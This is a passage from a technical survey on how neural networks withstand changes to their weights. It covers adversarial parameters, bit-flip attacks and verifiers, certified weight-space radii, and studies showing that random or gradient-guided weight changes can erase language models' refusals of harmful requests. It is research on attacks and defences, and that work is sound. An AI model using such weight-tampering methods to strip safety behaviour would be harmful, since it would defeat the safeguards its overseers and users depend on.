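A similar conflict appears in adversarial weight perturbation, which adds worst-case weight changes to adversarial training. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that training against small weight changes raised the best adversarial robustness somewhat, but training against large ones lowered it significantly. The paper attributes this to the network's limited capacity, since defending against large weight changes leaves less capacity for resisting modified inputs. These results describe the network's robustness with its trained weights, not after an attacker has changed them. The effect of changing different layers was still rarely explored as of December 2025, according to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*.

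Other recent defences protect the stored weights, but their tests measure a different failure. Duan and colleagues tested their 2026 defence, ParDef, against an attack they also call the adversarial parameter attack, citing the 2019 bit-flip paper for it. They measured the share of correctly labelled, unmodified images that the changed network gets wrong. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet32, ParDef reduced that share from 20% to 5% against an attacker who adapted to one part of the defence, and to 10% against one who adapted to several parts together. A perfect attack in Yu and colleagues' sense would score zero on this measure, because the changed network would still label every unmodified image correctly.

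ParDef might still give some protection against lost robustness, but its design gives reasons for doubt. One part secretly reorders and rescales the network's channels without changing its outputs. An attacker with the deployed weights can still compute gradients on them, and a perturbation budget proportional to each weight rescales with it. Another part stores the weights in an error-correcting code, which repairs small errors and rejects files with larger ones. That should stop careless tampering, but the code is not secret, so an attacker who rewrites the whole file could encode the new weights correctly. The last part averages the scores of several slightly noisy copies of the network and runs more copies when the top two classes are close. Adversarial parameters can leave the scores on normal images unchanged, so this check would have no change to detect until a modified image arrived.

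*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) likewise concerns networks that visibly stop working. Its attack uses no data and disrupts image classifiers, object detectors and language models by flipping the sign bits of a few critical weights. Its defence protects the most vulnerable sign bits, but would not stop Yu and colleagues' main attack, which changes each weight by at most 10% of its size and so never changes its sign.

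## Measuring the radius in the weights themselves

ParDef and the sign-bit defence protect the labels a network gives to unmodified images. A third measure, the weight-space radius, is also based on those labels. It is how far the weights can move before the network mislabels a given unmodified input.

### Definition

For an input x with correct label y, the weight-space radius is

r_w(x; θ) = max{ γ ≥ 0 : weights θ′ give x the label y for every θ′ with ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ γ }.

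The toy classifier's grey image has a weight-space radius of 0.0004 in the L∞ norm, which is its margin of 0.2 divided by the sum of its pixels, 500. A brighter image with the same margin would have a smaller radius, because each weight multiplies a larger pixel value. An all-black image, which the classifier labels B, keeps its label however the weights change.

As with the robustness radius, an attack gives an upper bound and a certificate gives a lower one.

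### A certificate for one layer

In 2020, Weng and colleagues adapted an existing certificate for input changes to cover weight changes. In their basic case, only one layer's weights change, so the inputs z to that layer are known exactly. Changing each weight by up to γ shifts the weighted sum in any of the layer's units by at most γ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the inputs' absolute values. Each unit's value before the ReLU therefore lies in a known range from l to u.

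The certificate next encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's whole input range is positive, both lines equal the input, as the ReLU does. If the whole range is negative, both lines are zero. If the range includes zero, both lines have slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper one meets the ReLU at both ends of the range.

Replacing every ReLU with its lines, layer by layer up to the output, encloses each score between two linear functions of the changed weights. The lowest value of a linear function within the budget takes one line of arithmetic:

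lowest score of the correct class = C − γ · ‖Ω‖₁ · ‖z‖₁.

Here Ω lists how strongly the lower bound on the correct class's score responds to each unit of the changed layer, and C is that bound's value at the unchanged weights. The upper bound on each wrong class's score has the same form with a plus sign. If the correct class's lower bound is above every wrong class's upper bound, the label is safe for that γ. Increasing γ only widens the bounds, so bisection finds the largest γ that passes this test.

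Suppose an input's values add up to 2 and the network has two hidden units, with values of 0.6 and 0.1 before the ReLU. The correct class's score is the sum of the hidden units' outputs, 0.7, and the only wrong class always scores 0.3. The budget applies to the first layer.

| γ tried | Range of unit 1 | Range of unit 2 | Lowest correct score | Above 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.01 | no |
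| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.325 | yes |
| 0.15 | 0.3 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.17 | no |
| 0.125 | 0.35 to 0.85 | −0.15 to 0.35 | 0.245 | no |

For γ = 0.1, unit 1 contributes at least 0.4. Unit 2's lower line has slope 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so unit 2 contributes at least 0.75 × (−0.1) = −0.075. Further steps converge on a certified radius of 0.108. The true radius is 0.15, because unit 2 cannot output less than zero and unit 1 has to fall to 0.3 by itself. The certified radius is smaller because the lower line includes negative values for unit 2.

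Bounding each score separately makes the certificate even looser. If a hidden unit feeds the correct class and a wrong class with equal weights, a change in that unit cancels out of the margin, but the certificate still includes the worst-case change in its bound on each score. Bounding the margin directly would avoid this.

### How tight the bounds are

Weng and colleagues tested the certificate on fully connected networks with ten layers, where layer 10 produces the scores. They compared the certificate with the size of the weight changes in Zhao and colleagues' fault sneaking attack. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

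| Dataset | Certified, layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Attack, layer 7 | Attack, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.000002 | 0.000026 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 | 0.042 | 0.073 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.000002 | 0.000024 | 0.00033 | 0.0117 | 0.025 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.000004 | 0.000056 | 0.0008 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.102 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.000004 | 0.00005 | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.15 |

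For layer 10 the certificate is exact for any one image, because no ReLU follows and each class has its own row of weights. An attacker does best by lowering every weight of the correct class by γ and raising every weight of the runner-up by γ, so the radius is the margin divided by 2‖z‖₁. The fault sneaking attack still needs a perturbation three to nine times this radius, but it has to do more than flip one label, so the gap doesn't show that the bound is loose.

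The certificate shrinks much faster than the attack's changes do in layers further from the output. On MNIST, it falls by a factor of about 4,000 between layers 10 and 7, while the attack's changes fall by a factor of 1.7. Weng and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable. The attack results mildly support this, but most of the drop in the certificate must come from the straight-line approximations, whose errors build up over the layers, as the researchers also point out.

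They also used the certificate to guide quantisation, the rounding of weights to a few levels. Their method minimises training loss while constraining each layer's rounded weights to stay within the median certified radius of 100 training images. This raised test accuracy by around 10% on an eight-layer SVHN network. For a six-layer network with 6-bit weights, accuracy was 83% when the limit was the largest of the 100 radii and 76.1% when the limit was ten times that.

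The gain more likely comes from using the certificate to choose which layers to keep closest to their original weights than from the guarantee itself. Each certified radius assumes that the other layers stay fixed, but quantisation changes them all, and half of the images have a radius below the median. Six bits also give only 33 levels, so neighbouring levels are at least a sixteenth of the layer's largest weight apart. Rounding on that scale could not stay within 0.000002 in any working network.

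### Why several layers are harder

When the weights in two layers change, the later layer multiplies its changed weights by inputs that have also changed. If two weights of 1 are applied in sequence, lowering one by γ makes their product 1 − γ, which is linear in γ. Lowering both makes it (1 − γ)² = 1 − 2γ + γ², where γ² is the product of two unknown changes. Linear bounds enclose a ReLU well but do not handle such products.

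Weng and colleagues therefore switch methods at the second changed layer. They use the single-layer certificate to find a range for each of that layer's inputs, and from there on they propagate only ranges. If an input to the layer lies between l and u, with l at least zero, a weight change of γ can add at most γu through it. (Their printed formula for the lower end has a plus sign where it needs a minus.)

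Ranges are easy to compute but don't capture how units' outputs vary together. Suppose two units always have equal outputs between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always zero, but the ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such overestimates accumulate over several layers.

Computing the radius exactly may be infeasible. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied how hard it is to decide whether any weights within given budgets can make a network fail. When the weights are fixed, exact verifiers describe a ReLU network with linear constraints and yes-or-no variables for whether each unit is on. When the weights are also unknown, the constraints contain products of unknowns, so they are no longer linear.

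Wurm proves that deciding whether a ReLU network's output stays positive for all allowed weights is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. The proof uses one fixed input, so it applies directly to the weight-space radius, although each weight has its own budget and some budgets are zero. The result holds even if the budgets shrink as the network grows. Deciding whether some allowed weights produce a specified set of outputs is equally hard, even for networks without ReLUs, for which the usual verification problems are easy.

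However, Wurm's construction needs some weights to act on two connections, as the weights of a convolutional layer do. It remains open whether the problem is as hard for ordinary fully connected networks, in which each weight acts on one connection. The case where only a single weight can change is also open.

### A margin bound in one formula

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound the margin without lines or bisection. For a change of up to γ in each weight of layer N, with at least one layer after it, the margin over class j falls by at most

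γ · ‖z‖₁ · (product of row sums) · ‖w_y − w_j‖₁.

The formula bounds the change layer by layer. Each unit of layer N shifts by at most γ‖z‖₁, and a ReLU never enlarges a shift. Each later layer multiplies the shift by at most its largest row sum, the largest total of absolute weights entering any one unit. The output layer then contributes the difference between the two classes' weights. For the last layer, Tsai and colleagues get 2γ‖z‖₁, the same as the exact result above.

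Dividing the margin by the factor that multiplies γ gives a certified radius. In the example with two hidden units, the margin is 0.4, ‖z‖₁ is 2 and the output weights also have a total size of 2, so the radius is at least 0.4/4 = 0.1. The lines gave 0.108, and the true radius is 0.15.

If all layers change, the bound adds up the layers' contributions. To derive it, the original weights are replaced with the new ones layer by layer, starting from the input. When layer k is replaced, the layers before it have already changed and those after it have not, so the formula above applies, except that the inputs z are no longer known. Tsai and colleagues use the largest values z could have, computed by running the network with every weight raised by γ. (In the first layer, weights on negative inputs are lowered instead.) This accounts for the products of changes with little computation.

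These bounds also become very loose in practice. Tsai and colleagues' MNIST network has layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units. With random weights at the usual scale, the row sums of the middle layers would be about 9 and 6, and the output difference would be about 6. The pixels of an MNIST digit add up to about 100. A change of γ in the first layer could then lower the margin by up to roughly 37,000γ, so with a margin of 10, the certified budget would be only 0.0003.

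Because the formula is simple, it can be included in the training loss. Tsai and colleagues added one penalty for the bound at γ = 0.01 and another for large row and column sums, then attacked the trained networks with a version of PGD that changes the weights. The area under the curve of accuracy against the attacker's weight budget was about twice as large for their best network as for one trained normally. When they stored the weights with two bits each, the robust network lost a third as much accuracy as the ordinary one. At a budget of 0.01, the bound is unlikely to guarantee any labels, but it evidently works as a penalty. In their experience, training directly on weights found by PGD was not effective.

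### Two meanings of adversarial accuracy under weight change

Adversarial accuracy for input changes lets the attacker choose a different change for each image. For weight changes, the same phrase can mean two different things:

- Each input faces the weights that are worst for it. The accuracy is the share of inputs with a weight-space radius of at least γ.
- One set of weights must serve for all inputs. The accuracy is the lowest that any single θ′ within γ can produce.

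Take a classifier with the score w·x + 0.1, where a positive score is correct for both test inputs, x = 1 and x = −1. The weight w starts at 0, so both inputs score 0.1. If w can change by up to 0.2, setting it to −0.2 makes the score of x = 1 negative, and setting it to 0.2 does the same for x = −1. No single value of w misclassifies both inputs, because x = 1 is misclassified only when w is below −0.1, and x = −1 only when w is above 0.1. The worst-case accuracy is therefore 0% if w is chosen separately for each input, and 50% if the same w is used for both.

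More inputs can widen the gap. Suppose each of 100 inputs is misclassified under a different weight change, and no change causes two of them to be misclassified. Accuracy is then 0% if the attacker can choose separate weights for each input and 99% if the attacker must choose one θ′ for the whole set. Accuracy with separate weights is never higher than with shared weights, because an input classified correctly under every allowed θ′ is also classified correctly under the shared one.

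Tsai and colleagues define their risk with separate weights for each input, counting an input as an error if any weights within the budget cause the network to mislabel it. The certificate of Weng and colleagues also treats one input at a time. Both correspond to an attacker who can see an input and alter the weights before the network processes it. Someone who tampers with a stored file has to commit to one set of weights for all future inputs, so the accuracy under shared weights is the relevant one. A certificate is still valid against this weaker attacker, but it may be far too pessimistic. Rounding requires neither accuracy, because the rounded weights are known and an engineer can test them.

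An attack that finds one θ′ with 60% accuracy shows that both accuracies are at most 60%, but breaking 40% of the images with a separate θ′ for each proves nothing about accuracy under a shared θ′. This distinction helps explain why Yu and colleagues found single images much easier to attack than VGG19 as a whole.

### Dependence on scale

A more basic problem is that an absolute weight-space radius can change when the network's function does not. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore gives the same scores for every input.

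The smallest example is a network that computes w₂·ReLU(w₁·x) and gives the correct label if the result is above 0.5. For x = 1 and weights (1, 1), the output is 1. The attacker's best move in the L∞ norm is to lower both weights by γ, and the label becomes wrong when (1 − γ)² = 0.5. With weights (10, 0.1), the network computes the same function, but the condition becomes (10 − γ)(0.1 − γ) = 0.5.

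| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Radius, absolute budget | Radius, proportional budget |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.050 | 0.293 |
| (100, 0.01) | 0.005 | 0.293 |

Further rescaling can make the absolute radius arbitrarily small. Under a proportional budget, the condition is (1 − γ)² = 0.5 in every row. The robustness radius and adversarial accuracy of a network with fixed weights don't have this scaling problem, since they depend only on the function the network computes.

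Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made the original argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showing that rescaling the weights can make a flat minimum, where small weight changes hardly raise the loss, arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. Flatness on an absolute scale therefore can't explain generalisation by itself, although it was a popular idea that networks generalise well if training ends in a flat minimum.

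Rescaling also affects Yu and colleagues' theorems, because they use absolute budgets. With the numbers used earlier, Theorem 4.2 required about 67 million hidden units. Dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 5,000 and multiplying the output weights by 5,000 leaves the scores unchanged, but it raises c from 0.01 to 50 and lowers b from 0.5 to 0.0001. The required width drops to 20/(0.0001 × 50 × 0.3), or about 13,333. The same function can therefore meet or fail the theorem's width requirement depending on how its weights are scaled. After the rescaling, a typical first-layer weight is about 0.000007, so a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker replace that layer completely.

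Their experiments use proportional budgets, which rule this out, so the theorems and the experiments measure distance differently. But a proportional budget doesn't allow a weight of zero to change, however much damage changing it could do. It is a suitable model of an attacker who wants to leave every weight looking much as it did, but not of a hardware fault.

Measuring changes in path products also removes the dependence on scale. A path runs from one input value through the hidden units to one score, and its product is all the weights along it multiplied together. Rescaling leaves every product unchanged, so in the example it is 1 in all three rows. If the network has one hidden layer and no biases, and no output weight changes sign, the size of each output weight can be moved inside the ReLU. Each score then changes by at most the largest input value times the total change in its path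 products. In every row of the example, the product has to fall by 0.5 before the classification can fail. Networks with more layers have many more paths, and Tsai and colleagues' small MNIST network has about 200 million for each score.

### Counting bits

For a quantised network stored in memory, the natural budget is the number of bits an attacker can flip. Each weight has finitely many possible values, so a verifier can in principle check them all and prove that no weight is vulnerable.

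Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built such a verifier, BFAVerifier, which they describe as the first of its kind. The networks it checks store each weight as a whole number times a step. For 8-bit weights, the step is the layer's largest weight divided by 127. Flipping the top bit of a weight stored as 85 turns it into −43, a change of 128 steps, while flipping the lowest bit changes it by one step. Two attacks that flip the same number of bits can therefore change the weights by very different amounts. Neither can push a weight far outside the layer's normal range, though, whereas flipping an exponent bit in a 32-bit weight can.

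A bit count still depends on scale. If a layer's largest weight is 1, the rounding step is about 0.008. Multiplying the weights entering one unit by 100, with the usual compensation in the next layer, could raise the step to about 0.8. Rounding would then turn every unscaled weight in the layer smaller than about 0.39 in magnitude into zero.

BFAVerifier assumes that the attacker changes one weight or bias by flipping up to n of its bits. If n is 4, an 8-bit weight can take 162 new values. To avoid testing each one separately, the tool replaces the weight with a range that covers them all, split at zero into a positive and a negative part. It then encloses the product of the unknown weight and its ReLU between lines, much as Weng and colleagues' certificate does. If the result is too loose to prove safety, the tool splits the range in half and tries again. In a comparison on 8-bit networks,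 this took 14.8 GPU-hours, while testing the values one by one took 488.

Any weights still in doubt go to an exact solver, which either proves them safe or returns a flip that breaks the network. The solver can handle this because only one weight changes at a time and it can take only a few values, which binary variables can encode.

Zhang and colleagues ran the verifier on small MNIST networks, using 20 images for each. With 8-bit weights, one flipped bit and unmodified images, the results were:

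| Hidden layers | Images proved safe | Images with a harmful flip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 10 units | 0 | 20 |
| 3 layers of 30 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 layers of 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 layers of 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 layers of 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 layers of 50 | 0 | 20 |

The paper says that the tool verified the absence of bit-flip attacks in all 2,160 tasks on these small networks, but 69 of the 120 verdicts in this table are counterexamples, so it must mean that the tool reached a verdict on every task. In every network, the line-based analysis alone proved more than 99% of the weights and biases safe, but one vulnerable weight is enough for an attack to succeed. Owners could use the list of remaining weights to decide which ones to protect. Larger networks generally did better, though the network with five layers of 50 units is a clear exception.

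The other test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Zhang and colleagues chose 55 pairs of network and safety property where they could prove the property held without faults, and tested each pair with up to one, two and four flips. Of these 165 tasks, the tool proved 14 safe, found harmful flips in 133 and ran out of time on 18. Almost all of the proved safety properties therefore depended on fault-free memory.

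The proofs for four bit flips assume that all four hit the same weight, so only the single-flip proofs cover every attack with that number of flips. Covering attacks on two weights would mean checking every pair, and a network with 130,000 weights has over 8 billion pairs. The largest networks in which Zhang and colleagues checked every weight had about 130,000 weights, far fewer than ResNet56 or VGG19.

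### What a certificate on unmodified inputs cannot exclude

Adversarial parameters are designed to keep the labels of unmodified inputs. A proof that every θ′ within γ keeps those labels therefore does not rule out such parameters, however large γ is.

For example, suppose a linear classifier gives an image a margin of 0.5. The image's pixels add up to 10, so its weight-space radius is 0.05. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1, so its robustness radius is at least 0.5. The classifier also receives 1,000 pixels that are black in every normal image and have weights of zero. An attacker sets those weights to −0.049, which is inside the certified budget. No normal image's score changes, as in the constructions for wide networks, but brightening the black pixels by about 0.01 removes the whole margin. The attack cuts the robustness radius by a factor of about 50 but leaves the image's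 weight-space radius at 0.05.

Ruling this out requires a certificate that the label is correct for every combination of weights θ′ within γ and input x′ within ε. Even the first layer then multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extends line-based bounds to changes at any point of a network's computation, not just its inputs, so the tools for a joint bound exist, but the bound may not be tight on a large network.

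For single weights, Zhang and colleagues have already computed joint certificates. They ran each task with unmodified images and again with every pixel free to move by up to r = 2 or r = 4, presumably in grey levels. The original networks were robust in all of these neighbourhoods. Adding up their results for two larger networks, with three and five hidden layers of 100 units, at 4 and 8 bits and for all three limits on the number of flips, gives:

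| Input change r | Tasks | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 239 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 240 | 232 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 240 | 141 | 11 | 88 |

In at least seven tasks with r = 2, the image had a certified robustness radius of at least 2 before any bits were flipped. No allowed flip could change the label of the unmodified image, but some flip created a failing input within 2 grey levels of it. These flips are proven adversarial parameters for a single image in a trained network of modest size. There are fewer distinct images than tasks, because a flip that works within a limit of one bit also works within a limit of two or four. The proofs also don't show whether the flips reduce accuracy on other images.

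For 141 of the 240 tasks with r = 4, the same table records a proof that changing the permitted number of bits in any one weight cannot bring a failing input within 4 grey levels of the image. This is consistent with the existence theorems, which assume that the attacker can change thousands of weights at once.

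## Worst-case and random weight changes

BFAVerifier checks every flip within its limit, so it can find a harmful one even if only one weight in the network is vulnerable. Faulty memory flips bits at random and would usually hit one of the other weights. We therefore need to separate two claims about a weight budget γ:

- Existence: at least one set of weights within γ is vulnerable.
- Frequency: a random change within γ is likely to produce vulnerable weights.

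The theorems of Yu and colleagues prove existence but give no frequency.

### What one vulnerable point proves

If the parameters θ_a are adversarial and no unmodified test image has a margin of exactly zero, then every set of weights in some small ball around θ_a is also adversarial, because the scores change continuously with the weights.

If this ball lies within the budget, its radius is at most γ/2, because it must also exclude the trained weights θ, which are robust. In the L∞ norm, the ball and the budget are both cubes with one dimension per weight. With two weights, the ball fills at most a quarter of the budget, and with ten weights at most a thousandth. With a million weights, it fills at most 2^−1,000,000 of the budget, or about 10^−301,030, so random sampling would almost certainly never find it.

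Continuity guarantees only this ball, but the full set of adversarial parameters may be far larger. In the toy classifier, random changes often produce adversarial parameters. The deliberate change raised 500 weights by 0.01 and lowered the other 500 by 0.01. If each weight instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the absolute values of the weights still add up to about 10, as they did after the deliberate change. The grey image's margin then typically falls between 0.04 and 0.36, and the image keeps its label in about nine draws out of ten. In about 97% of draws, its robustness radius falls below a quarter of the original 0.2.

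If each weight could change by at most 10%, however, a random change would leave the radius at almost exactly 0.2. A proof that a damaging weight change exists is therefore consistent with almost any frequency of such changes among random ones.

### The loss-change indicator

Sun and colleagues compare worst-case and random changes by their effect on the loss. Their indicator is the largest rise in the loss that any weight change a of size γ can cause:

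Δ_max(θ) = max over ‖a‖ = γ of [ L(θ + a) − L(θ) ].

Here L is the average loss on a set of unmodified inputs. The definition also allows a limit on how many weights change.

Finding the weight change that raises the loss most is infeasible, but it can be estimated from the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights. A small change a raises the loss by about a · g. If the L2 norm of a is limited to γ, the worst change points along g and raises the loss by about γG, where G is the length of g. If the L∞ norm is limited to γ, the worst change moves every weight by γ in whichever direction raises the loss, which is the fast gradient sign method applied to weights. If only n weights may change, the method changes the n whose gradients are largest in magnitude. Some other change might do more damage, so the measured effect of the estimated worst change is a lower bound on the worst case.

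Their Theorem 1 compares this with a random change of the same L2 length. It starts from the approximation

L(θ + a) − L(θ) ≈ a · g + ½ aᵀHa,

where H is the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describe its curvature. For a random direction, a and −a are equally likely, so the first term averages to zero. In the second term, the products of different entries of a also average to zero, and the square of each entry averages γ²/k, where k is the number of weights. The average rise in the loss is therefore about

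γ² · tr(H) / (2k),

where tr(H)/k is the average curvature per weight.

For example, suppose G is 2 and the average curvature is 3. With γ = 0.01, the worst change raises the loss by about 0.02, and a random change raises it by 0.00015 on average. With γ = 0.001, these increases are 0.002 and 0.0000015. Making γ ten times smaller therefore reduces the worst-case increase by a factor of 10 and the average random increase by a factor of 100.

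Individual random changes can have a first-order effect even though the first term averages to zero. The theorem also gives the distribution of |a · g|/(γG), the size of this effect as a share of the worst first-order effect. This share equals the absolute cosine between the random direction and the gradient. It is typically about 1/√k, because a random direction spreads its length over all k dimensions and the gradient is only one of them. With a million weights, a random change therefore has about a thousandth of the worst first-order effect. The most harmful of 10,000 random changes has a share of only about 0.4%. The chance that a single random change reaches 10% is less than 10^−2000.

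Sun and colleagues compared random and gradient-guided weight changes in a small language model, using an L2 budget of 0.0005. Of 10,000 random changes, 99.5% altered the loss by less than 0.00007. They estimated that the gradient-guided change would alter it by 0.044, over 600 times as much. The random changes had nearly three times the effect that the first-order formula predicts, perhaps because the formula leaves out curvature.

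### When random changes catch up

The main experiments in Sun et al. (2021) use the L∞ norm, so the worst-case and random changes both move every weight by the full budget and differ only in their signs. The table shows ResNet-34's accuracy after each kind of change.

| Change to each weight | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, gradient-guided | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
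| none | 72.5% | 72.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | 72.5% | 62.2% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.001 | 72.5% | 22.2% | 94.3% | 36.1% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% | 75.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

(Where the table repeats the starting accuracy for a random change, the true figure is within 0.1 points of it.)

At a budget of 0.001 on ImageNet, the accuracy gap between random and worst-case changes is 50 points. At 0.01, random changes also do serious damage, reducing accuracy to 30.3%. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore needs roughly a tenth of the random budget for similar damage. Counting only the first-order effect would give a thousandth, but the curvature term grows faster with the budget. That term is also much larger in the L∞ norm, because moving each of k weights by γ gives an L2 length of γ√k. The average rise in loss from random changes is then γ² · tr(H)/2,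 which sums the curvature of all the weights instead of averaging it.

The gap between worst-case and random changes is wider when only a few weights may change. Changing 100 weights, chosen by gradient, by 1 each reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1%. Changing 100 random weights by the same amount had no measurable effect, though changing them by 10 each reduced accuracy to 0.2%.

Sun and colleagues also found that normalisation layers were the most sensitive to gradient-guided changes, both in ResNet-34 and in a Transformer (the architecture behind most language models). They suggest that a slight change in scale in these layers could disturb the whole network.

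The indicator measures damage to the network's performance on unmodified inputs, and adversarial parameters are meant to avoid that damage. The same reasoning would apply to the loss on PGD-modified inputs, as long as that loss varies smoothly with the weights. A random weight change within a small budget should then rarely reduce robustness by much.

### Random baselines for adversarial parameters

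Yu and colleagues tested this on their two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, with random changes under the same limits as their search.

| Weight budget | VGG19 accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Rate | ResNet56 accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 45% | | 83.1% | 48.5% | |
| 2% | 80% | 39% | 0.13 | 82.9% | 48.0% | 0.004 |
| 4% | 80% | 37% | 0.17 | 82.7% | 48.0% | 0.011 |
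| 6% | 79% | 36% | 0.20 | 82.3% | 47.5% | 0.022 |
| 8% | 78% | 35% | 0.22 | 81.7% | 46.6% | 0.039 |
| 10% | 78% | 34% | 0.24 | 81.0% | 45.5% | 0.061 |

At a budget of 10%, the random rates are 0.24 and 0.06, while the search reached 0.79 and 0.98.

ResNet56's adversarial accuracy falls very nearly with the square of the budget, as Theorem 1 would suggest. It drops by 0.5, 1.0, 1.9 and 3.0 points at budgets of 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. An exactly quadratic drop ending at 3.0 would give 0.5, 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0. Ordinary accuracy follows the same pattern. The theorem does not strictly apply to either measure, because neither is a smooth loss.

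By contrast, more than half of VGG19's 11-point loss in adversarial accuracy occurs at the smallest budget, where a quadratic would predict a loss of less than half a point. This may be because gradient masking inflated the starting accuracy of 45% and a little noise in the weights removed the masking. At this budget, the search lowered adversarial accuracy by 7 points and random changes lowered it by 6, so random changes alone can produce most of VGG19's rate of 0.15.

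Random exchanges of weights in 8, 12 and 16 of VGG19's matrices lowered adversarial accuracy to 23%, 20% and 19%, further than the optimised exchanges did. But they also lowered ordinary accuracy to 67%, 61% and 57%, so Yu and colleagues count them as failed attacks. The optimised exchanges left ordinary accuracy at 72% to 76%, which made the damage harder to notice. On ResNet56, random exchanges were nearly harmless, with rates of at most 0.06, whereas the optimised ones reached 0.45 to 0.71.

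Yu and colleagues conclude that adversarial parameters are sparse around the trained weights. This is reasonable if parameters must reach a high rate to count as adversarial. But if a rate of 0.2 is enough, a typical random change to VGG19 at a budget of 6% produces adversarial parameters, so they are common.

Random tests also cannot show how rare the high rates are. If 1,000 independent draws all fail to produce an attack, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of changes would succeed. Such a test could not distinguish a share of one in a billion from one of 10^−301,030.

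### Safety basins in language models

Language models write text instead of choosing a label, so researchers measure how often their responses pass a test, for example by answering correctly or refusing a harmful request. The studies below that use harmful requests mostly state them plainly, so their scores correspond to accuracy, not adversarial accuracy.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes to four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna. They scaled each random direction so that its norm in every layer matched the norm of that layer's weights. A step of 0.1 changes each layer's weights by 10% of their norm. At steps between −0.5 and 0.5, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse. Small changes preserved nearly all refusals, but with larger changes the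 refusals disappeared almost as abruptly as in a step function. They called the region where the model keeps refusing a safety basin.

They detected refusals by keywords, so a model too damaged to write sentences also counted as unsafe. At both ends of the range, LLaMA2 produced strings of unrelated words. But its writing remained fluent up to steps of about 0.4, and a separate safety classifier showed a similar basin, so broken language doesn't fully explain the loss of refusals.

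To compare models, Peng and colleagues average the safety margin, which is the percentage of requests refused, over the steps and three random directions. This score, called VISAGE, was 90.4 for LLaMA3, 85.3 for LLaMA2 and 82.0 for Mistral. For Vicuna, they give 77.4 in one table and 73.3 in another. Before any weight change, all four models refused at least 97.5% of a larger set of 520 requests, so an ordinary safety test would barely have distinguished them.

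VISAGE averages over step sizes, much as the mean robustness radius averages over input budgets. As printed, though, its formula includes only changed models that still refuse at least some requests, so a narrow basin with steep walls could score as high as a wide one. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave width to future work, whereas *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats the score as a measure of volume.

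That paper averages over 100 random directions instead of three, which makes the estimate more precise but no more informative about the worst case. The same limit applies to *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), which reports that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had a VISAGE score of 56.1 after repair with its method, higher than with any competing method it tested. A high score is evidence that a model tolerates random weight changes, but it doesn't show that the model would withstand deliberate tampering.

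### Basins and cliffs at the same distance

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of change at the same L2 length. They tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. For random changes, they added independent Gaussian noise to every weight. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell as follows:

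| Standard deviation of the noise | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues say that scores do not change at all inside a basin. Their safety score fits this claim, since it stayed perfect up to 0.001, but their coding score declined gradually before it collapsed.

The worst-case test used a search for the most damaging weight change of the same length as the random ones. With the changes it found, every capability of every tested model was already at its worst value at the smallest step plotted. Even more damaging changes may exist, but the failures found are enough to show that the models are vulnerable.

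From 100,000 samples, they also conclude with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score perfect at a noise level of 0.01, and over 65% at 0.02. These noise levels are hard to interpret because the paper gives the size of the safety basin as 0.003 in one passage and 0.03 in another. Even if exactly 90% of directions were harmless, a great many others could be harmful, so the estimate is compatible with the cliff.

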